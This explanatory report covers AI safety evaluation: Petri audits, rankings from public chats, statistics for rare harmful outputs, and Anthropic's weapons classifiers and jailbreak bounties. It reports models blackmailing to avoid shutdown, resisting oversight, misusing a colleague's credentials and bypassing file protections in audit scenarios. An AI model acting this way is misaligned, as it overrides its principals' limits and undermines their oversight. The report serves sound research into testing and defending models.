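The weakness is easy to understand, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Newer public collections include *sharetrawl* (2026), which has 244,484 conversations that users of nine platforms chose to share. Like ShareGPT, it probably leaves out much that people prefer to keep private. Nobody seems to have checked the newer collections against private logs as Sheahan and Carroll checked WildChat.

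### How Petri builds and scores its scenarios

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that other companies will see the results as neutral.

An audit starts with a seed instruction, a short description of a situation that a researcher wants to explore. In one of the examples in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a hospital asks an AI system to review a patient's case. Among the files is a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, along with a settings file that would let the AI switch off the monitoring. Three models then take part:

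1. The auditor plays the hospital administrator and invents the files and the tool outputs. If the model under test refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
2. The target, the model under test, replies and uses the simulated tools.
3. The judge reads the transcript, picks out the important passages, and scores the target from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions. Some are specific, such as deceiving the user, and one, "misaligned behavior", is a catch-all for anything concerning.

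Anthropic rescales the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them over all seeds. In the first release, five models served as auditors and judges on 111 seeds, which gave 2,775 sets of scores per target. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds and used two auditors and three judges.

Petri is a worst-case-weighted test, and each kind of misbehaviour counts according to how many seeds could provoke it. Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary", says that Petri is not primarily meant to be a benchmark, and advises readers to compare models instead of interpreting the absolute scores. Comparisons also depend on the choice of seeds, because if two models have different weaknesses, adding seeds that target one of those weaknesses can reverse the models' order.

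Not all the seeds are high-stakes, either. In one, the user believes that a doctor is poisoning them, which mostly tests whether the model encourages a delusion. In another, the user communicates only in up and down arrows.

### Eleven models in nearly the same order

To compare companies, Sheahan and Carroll dropped OpenAI's categories, because each company sets its own rules for what a model may say. They ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies it judged to contain anything misaligned. A model's score was the share of its replies that were flagged, so an invented date could count as much as a usable weapon plan.

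For Petri, Sheahan and Carroll used a chart from *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a post by Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Leike refers to "automated auditing" without naming Petri. Some points on the chart have no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represent.

Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. These two figures are enough to work out what differed. With d as the gap between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, the formula is

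Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For 11 models, a Spearman correlation of 0.973 means the squared differences in rank add up to 6. Since only two pairs of models were reversed and there were no ties, one model must have moved two places and the two models it passed must have moved one place each (4 + 1 + 1). The other eight models had the same rank in both lists.

An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, and Sheahan and Carroll concede that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't detect a leniency that the company's models share. When Anthropic compared judges for Petri, it found some evidence of such leniency, with GPT-5 rating GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than other judges did. But favouritism would more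 likely have reduced the agreement between the WildChat ranking and Anthropic's chart, because it would have moved OpenAI's models up only the WildChat ranking. Repeating the ranking with a judge from a third company would be an easy way to test for favouritism.

### Two explanations for the agreement

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. A model that handles everyday requests well may also tend not to deceive its operators or undermine oversight, in which case ordinary chats provide evidence about safety in grave cases too. Alternatively, ordinary failures, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, may account for much of Petri's total. In that case, both tests measure general quality and provide little evidence about grave cases.

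Ten thousand ordinary conversations give a model almost no opportunity for sabotage, so a WildChat score is evidence about sabotage only if the behaviour it measures correlates with sabotage across models.

There is some evidence that models' scores on different safety behaviours rise and fall together. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that a single underlying factor explained 60.2% of the variance, while the next explained 7.8%. Strategic deception, one of the more serious behaviours, followed the common factor more closely than any other. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals, which followed one main dimension across very different harms. This suggests that how a model handles one kind of request it ought to refuse is informative about how it handles others,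 but it leaves open whether the same is true of misbehaviour that nobody requested.

Self-preservation, one of the risks that Petri targets, was almost unrelated to Petrova and Burden's common factor. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability, so about half of its variance may reflect how capable the model is. Petrova and Burden add that developers may apply similar training to every objective, which would make the behaviours correlate without any deeper connection.

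Leike's account gives a reason to take that last possibility seriously. Anthropic wrote training data to counter agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and he reports that the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. If a developer can remove one grave failure with targeted training, evaluators may not be able to tell from a model's ordinary chats whether the developer has done so. Leike also thinks it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but malicious version of Claude.

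The two tests could also agree because models improved over time. Leike describes large improvements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google during 2025, and two tests that both give newer models better results will rank a mix of old and new models similarly, even if they measure different things.

### How to separate them

The most direct experiment would be to split Petri's total. Researchers would rank the models once on grave behaviours, such as sabotage and subverting oversight, and once on ordinary failures, then compare each ranking with WildChat's. If WildChat predicted the grave ranking among models of similar age and capability, that would support the idea of a broad signal. If it matched only the ranking on ordinary failures, the 0.973 would be weak evidence about grave risks.

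Many of the tools for this comparison already exist. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports 22 kinds of misaligned behaviour for four models, and Petri Bloom, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* recommends for measuring a single behaviour, could supply more scenarios of each kind. However, recent models may score close to zero on the most serious behaviours, which would leave many ties and make any ranking noisy. Researchers could avoid this problem by training one copy of a model to misbehave only in rare, high-stakes situations and checking whether its WildChat score changes. This would show whether a model can behave worse in those situations without a change in its WildChat score, but not how often that happens in released models.

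No published work seems to have run either experiment. The closest is *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), which studied models that exceed what the user asked for. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions short and had an auditor continue them towards a risky situation. In one scenario, the target model has to submit code, its own credentials fail, and a colleague's working credentials are in a nearby file. When a judge compared transcripts with real ones, it mistook these continuations for real 42% of the time, compared with 29% for Petri scenarios built from scratch. It chose the original sessions 43% of the time.

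Each of the three models tested did worst in a different scenario. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused a colleague's credentials most often, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed file protections, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 most often treated a question as an instruction to change something. On a general 10-point scale of overeagerness, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and scores varied more by scenario than by model.

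The results also show how an average can hide a serious failure. The targeted behaviour occurred in 1% to 94% of audits, depending mostly on the scenario, and in only 1% to 6% of audits in the credentials scenario. If the three rates were averaged, the full difference between the best and worst models on credentials would change the total by less than two points. Petri's total could hide differences in the same way, but Lim and Neo did not score the models on WildChat, so their results can't show what explains the agreement.

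### Why successive models are harder to rank

The near-perfect agreement across companies seems to conflict with the results for Challenging Prompts, which predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 large changes between successive OpenAI models. Adding up the nine content categories that Williams and colleagues list for each model gives a comparison closer to the one between WildChat and Petri.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
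|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 answers in traffic, added up | 195 | 233 | 225 | 274 |
| Failure rate on Challenging Prompts, equal weights | 7.7% | 11.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% |

Both rows rise, fall and rise again, so the hard set matched the direction of every change in the total. The sizes of the changes were very different, though. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the hard set halved, while failures in traffic fell by about 3%. As a result, GPT-5.4 is second best on the hard set and worst in traffic, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is zero. Four models are too few to read much into that correlation, but it is far below 0.973.

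WildChat is also much less accurate at comparing models from the same company. Williams and colleagues found that it identified the better of two GPT-5-series models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked their five OpenAI models within each category, the average correlation with the real ranking was 0.57.

The main difference is probably how far apart the models are. In Petrova and Burden's results, the 24 models range from 2.92 to 4.66 on a five-point scale, but those ranked sixth to eighteenth lie within 0.55 of one another. Almost any reasonable test can separate the top of such a list from the bottom, but changing the prompts or judge can reorder neighbours. Successive versions from one company are often neighbours, and a total score for each model also averages out the changes in single categories that the 7-of-13 figure counts. Challenging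 Prompts also tend to favour newer models, unlike a random sample of WildChat.

An outsider choosing between companies' models can use public chats to get a reasonable first ranking, at least for ordinary failures. But a developer deciding whether to replace a model with its next version needs to know which categories got worse and by how much, and both WildChat and Challenging Prompts are poor measures of that.

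## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to one request in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests, sampled at random from its traffic, has about a 1% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). If users then send 1,000,000 requests, the expected number of failures is ten, and at least one is almost certain. The test sample was representative but far too small. OpenAI's replays of past conversations were hundreds of times larger, but still too small to reliably catch failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

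Adversarial testing finds failures much faster than random sampling. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deliberate search loses the probability of those failures, which random sampling preserves. Researchers have two main ways to estimate the probability of failures that random sampling rarely finds. They can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a modest test, or they can sample from something that fails more often and then correct the result.

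### The probability behind a refusal

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. If two requests are each tried once, the model may refuse both even though their elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of a million.

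Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much evaluators can miss by collecting only one answer to each request. They sent five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. For each request, they first collected one answer, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

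| Requests with at least one harmful answer | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5 7B until about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that.

A small model graded the answers, over three million for each target, and at that scale even a very accurate grader can give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refused would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. The Olmo result suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, because even if every flag on Olmo's answers was a mistake, the error rate was only about one in 50,000. Unless the grader made many more mistakes on the other models' refusals, most of the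 large increases are real.

Jones and colleagues define three measures of the risk from n requests:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n requests.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each request once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

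Aggregate risk can differ greatly from the risk posed by the worst single request. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single request is dangerous. If one request has a 50% chance and the others have none, the aggregate risk is similar, at 50%, but an attacker who finds that request and sends it ten times will almost certainly succeed.

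### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

All three measures depend on requests that are riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate how risky those would be with extreme value theory, the statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line far out in the tail:

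log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that one request in n exceeds. By definition, S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

In the paper, the last formula has −b instead of +b, which is a sign error. Converting the score back into a probability gives p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n))), which simplifies to

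−log p(n) = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)

The exponent is negative, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is less than one.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. For simplicity, the forecasts below use only these two points.

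| One request in … | has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The riskiest request in the test would produce the behaviour about once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest in a deployment of 100,000 requests about once in 60. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%. The published forecasts are far closer to the measured values than that, so the sign is presumably wrong only in the text.

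Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of curves. Using a straight line assumes that it follows the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify this informally, by analogy with the way a model's error falls as developers use more computing power in training. They suggest that later work should check which family fits each case.

### How close the forecasts came

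The main experiment covered 10 questions about dangerous chemicals and 9 about biological agents. For each question, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 requests designed to draw out the answer. They then split the requests into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could compute from a model's internals without sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

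The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary requests largely determine its forecast for extreme ones.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, mean error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, mean error in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, mean error in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |
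| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The mean error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that mean covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the tenfold range were off by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of these large errors probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02, and mistaking one in a trillion for one in a billion is unlikely to change a release decision.

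The mean error for worst-query risk fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test requests to 1.3 with 1,000. With only 100 requests, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the sample, which is not very far into the tail.

A perfect fit would produce forecasts that are too low about 63% of the time, although Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method would underestimate half of the time. Their forecast is the level that one request in n exceeds, and the riskiest of n random requests exceeds that level with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.63. Their method's forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, so it tends to overestimate, which is the safer mistake. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models to write attacks, its forecasts were also slightly too high, and the overestimate grew the further they extrapolated. This is likely to matter when extrapolating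 from 1,000 requests to a billion.

The method also worked on less hostile inputs. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice with an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage shrank when no prompt in the test had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. The average errors were then 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline.

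Every model in these experiments dates from 2024. Jones and colleagues assumed that test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution, but they point out that this can fail because real attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. The requests in the main experiment were machine-written attempts to extract a particular fact, so n counts attempts of that kind, not all messages in traffic. The length of time covered by a forecast for 90,000 attempts therefore depends on how often people make such attempts.

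### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting, which helps a developer anticipate when failures will emerge as use grows, from directly estimating the probability of a particular rare event. Importance sampling is a standard method for direct estimation. The evaluator draws from a distribution in which the event is common, then weights each draw by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the sampled one.

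For example, suppose a model has only three possible answers to a request, and evaluators have a sampler, an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers far more often.

| Answer | Probability, real model | Probability, sampler | Weight | Expected in 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 300 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00006 | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 150 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00004 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 50 |

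The weighted count of harmful answers is 150 × 0.0002 + 50 × 0.0004 = 0.05. Dividing by 500 draws gives 0.0001, which is the real model's true failure rate. If the evaluators had drawn 500 answers from the real model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

Real models have far too many possible answers to list, but evaluators need the two probabilities only for the answers they draw. A language model assigns a probability to each word as it writes, so anyone who can run both models can calculate both probabilities.

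The method fails when the sampler produces some kind of failure much less often than the real model does. Suppose a harmful answer C accounts for half of the real model's failures, and has probability 0.0001 in the real model but 0.00001 in the sampler. Evaluators who draw 500 answers will miss C about 99.5% of the time and report half the true failure rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. The other 0.5% of the time, C gets a weight of 10 and the estimate jumps to about 0.02, 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but almost none of them is close to the true rate.

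Grading errors also cause more trouble here. If the grader wrongly labels one refusal as harmful, the error adds 1.67 / 500, or about 0.0033, to an estimate that should be 0.0001.

### What importance sampling achieved

Angell and colleagues built their samplers by altering each target model to make it more likely to give unsafe answers. A sampler that differs too much from the original model produces erratic weights, so they blended the two and used a tenth of the requests to find the setting that gave the steadiest estimates. For each of the 313 requests, they then compared an estimate of the elicitation probability from 1,000 draws with one from 10,000 ordinary answers, and most of the estimates agreed. They report that, across their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

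The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one failure on average, but 37% of such sets contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the ordinary answers contained no failure, and acknowledge that their reference values are less reliable at low rates. They publish estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

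Angell and colleagues also found that importance sampling worked for sycophancy and invented facts, testing each on 20 leading but harmless questions. It saved more samples on sycophancy, which was rarer in the models they tested.

The estimates made it possible to test how much wording matters with little compute. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rephrasing. An evaluator who tests only one wording of a question may therefore misjudge the probability of a harmful answer to a slightly different wording by a factor of about 200,000.

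Angell and colleagues also tried to predict risk on unseen requests. They randomly put 30% of the rephrased requests in a test set and treated the rest as a deployment. If F is the share of test requests with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but with 25 versions of each question, nearly every question appeared in both sets. The result therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar questions, but not that it works for new questions.

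The largest practical obstacle is that the method requires access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, both to build the sampler and to calculate probabilities. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can download those of open models, but outside evaluators normally can't get them for commercial models. The experiments also covered only single exchanges with small models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning and to longer conversations, but haven't tried it.

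### Other ways to reach the tail

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without building a separate sampler. They periodically shift their effort to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. On safety tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives.

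Eshra and colleagues' method uses only a model's replies, so it works on commercial systems. It calculates a small probability as the product of larger ones. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce an answer of more than 1,000 words, a tenth of those produce more than 4,000, and a tenth of those produce more than 10,000, then 1 prompt in 1,000 produces an answer of more than 10,000 words. At each stage, the evaluator generates new prompts by varying the ones that passed the current threshold. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries.

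Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long answers and, in the open models, endless repetition. Both failures cost money but are not dangerous, and both vary in degree, as the method requires. The prompts are strings of word fragments that a fixed procedure picks at random, and the estimates change substantially when the procedure does. Eshra and colleagues say that the results provide a common standard for comparing models and don't estimate how often a failure occurs in real use.

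A simpler approach is to repeat the prompts whose results are most uncertain. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) update their estimate for each prompt after every answer and choose the prompt whose next answer should reduce the uncertainty most. This saved more than 40% of the samples on tests of agents. It saved almost none on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, because GPT-4o mini responded to nearly all of them in the same way. The method has no basis for choosing among prompts that all look equally safe.

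### How large a test a claim about rare harm needs

Without such methods, a developer who wants to claim that a rare harm is under control has to rely on a clean test. Kaur calculates how large that test must be by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model is unsafe and fails at rate p. Under the other, it is acceptable and fails at half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. If a test of n prompts finds no failures, the odds that the model is the unsafe one are multiplied by

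[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Cutting the odds by a factor of K therefore takes about 2 × ln(K) / p prompts. The table shows rounded results from this formula.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Halve the odds | Cut them tenfold | Cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 140 | 460 | 910 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,400 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 140,000 | 460,000 | 920,000 |

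Kaur also explains how to choose the column. A developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe, multiplied by the harm of releasing an unsafe model, are no greater than the harm of an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the odds are even before the test, the test result has to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. If it were a million times as bad, the test would need to be only three times as large, because the required size grows with the logarithm of that ratio. If the failure were ten times rarer, the test would have to be ten times as large.

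If 100,000 prompts is the largest feasible test, a test with no failures can't halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons category falls below that rate, since nobody has reliable rates for these categories. For any that do, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Comparing two models takes far more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. Detecting a halving from a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 3.7 million prompts per model.

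A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the failure is more common. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 prompts to distinguish an unsafe model from a safe one that fails half as often. If the unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts, a clean result cuts the odds that the tested model is unsafe about 14-fold. A single failure also cuts them, about sevenfold, because the unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. If the unsafe model would fail on 1 in 100,000 prompts, a clean result lowers the odds by about 0.3%, while a single failure doubles them.

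A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt than a list of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed attempts would provide less evidence than one failed attempt with the original campaign. Developers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that they routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

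Kaur's sample sizes assume independent trials at the model's own failure rate. Importance sampling avoids that assumption, so Angell and colleagues could estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. Ruling out that rate with a failure-free test would take about 30,000 trials. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers an evaluator has to sample for a given request, but not the number of different requests they have to try.

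### One set of measurements for both weightings

A developer could get both weightings from the same data by estimating the elicitation probability of each request in a random sample of real traffic. The average would be the frequency-weighted failure rate, and the highest values, extrapolated with the Gumbel-tail method, would describe the worst case. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage, and Angell and colleagues call a realistic distribution of harmless prompts an extremely valuable next step, but neither group ran its method on real traffic.

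Weights can also correct for evaluators deliberately choosing which requests to test. The example service in the first section receives ten requests per million for help with a biological weapon. If evaluators write 1,000 such requests and the model fails on 20, the estimated failure rate in traffic is 2% × 10 per million, or one in 5 million requests. Random sampling would need about 15 million requests to have a 95% chance of finding even one such failure. Williams and colleagues proposed this kind of correction for deployment simulation.

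The result can't be more accurate than the estimate of prevalence. If the ten requests come from a log of one million messages, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per million, a wider relative range than the uncertainty from the 1,000 test prompts. The evaluators' wording is probably a larger source of error, because rephrasing a question can change its elicitation probability by several powers of ten. Real requests are the best guide to how people phrase things, so traffic data is useful even for a worst-case test, which ignores prevalence.

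Importance sampling requires a sampler that can produce every request the real distribution can. It also cannot correct for kinds of request that never appeared in the logs, because their share of traffic is unknown and so their weights cannot be calculated.

The methods also estimate the probability of failures but not their severity, so even a perfect estimate would not be enough to choose between the two fixes in the first section.

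## Anthropic's weapons classifiers, tested on attackers and on ordinary users

A developer who puts a filter on a chatbot needs to know how many dangerous requests it stops and how many harmless ones it stops by mistake. Weapons requests are too rare in traffic to measure how many the filter stops, so evaluators have to write attacks. They can only measure mistaken refusals on ordinary conversations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a set of filters against weapons requests stopped more than 95% of a large collection of attacks and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

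### Filters trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that run alongside the chatbot. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Both cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

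The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which kinds of content are permitted and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every kind of content on the list, and software then rewrites them in other languages, other phrasings and the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on this synthetic data and on harmless requests written by contractors. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

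Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. They reason that a non-expert needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so one lucky answer is of little use. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of N steps. If every step required a detailed answer, a ten-step project would succeed about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Their own version gives some credit for partial answers, and they present it only as an illustration. Because the protection comes from the number of steps, someone who needs help with only one step would get it 60% of the time.

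### What the attackers achieved

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering a bounty of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten weapons questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attacks took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

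None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks that much will stop a lot of attacks, so the bounty is weak evidence about any filter a company could realistically use. Anthropic then built an improved version from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. The version it tested in most detail covered only chemical weapons.

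Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

The 86% is high partly because of how Sharma and colleagues chose the prompts. They discarded any attack that failed against a model with no safety training. When they reran a tenth of the bounty hunters' own queries, only about 14% succeeded against the chatbot without classifiers, and 0.5% succeeded with the prototype's two classifiers. The classifiers cut successful attacks by a factor of about 20 on the selected prompts and 28 on the bounty hunters' queries. This relative improvement is more informative than either success rate without classifiers, because those rates depend on who wrote the attacks.

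In February 2025, Anthropic tested a less restrictive filter on human attackers in a seven-day public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

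Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on its own service it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and patch the weaknesses they found. Both points are fair for a novice, but the first is weaker for a trained chemist, who could judge many answers by reading them.

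### What ordinary users would have noticed

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues ran the improved classifiers on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying Claude.ai users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant. This is little reassurance, because a filter on top of a model can add refusals but can hardly remove any, so some true rise was to be expected. If the 19 were all extra blocks, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 0.6%.

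The 0.38% figure also depends on how narrow the target is. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

Anthropic also used both weightings to set the thresholds. It chose the settings that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of refusals on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Looser limits of 5% applied to WildChat's single requests and to OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts for testing over-refusal. These limits imply how many false refusals one blocked attack is worth without stating it, since raising the 0.5-point limit to 1 would have caught more attacks. Choosing 0.5 is a judgment about product quality that a safety test can't make.

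### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, the last of which Anthropic considers ready for production. The exchange classifier classifies each answer together with the request that led to it. The two-stage system adds a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations, which takes almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

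| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

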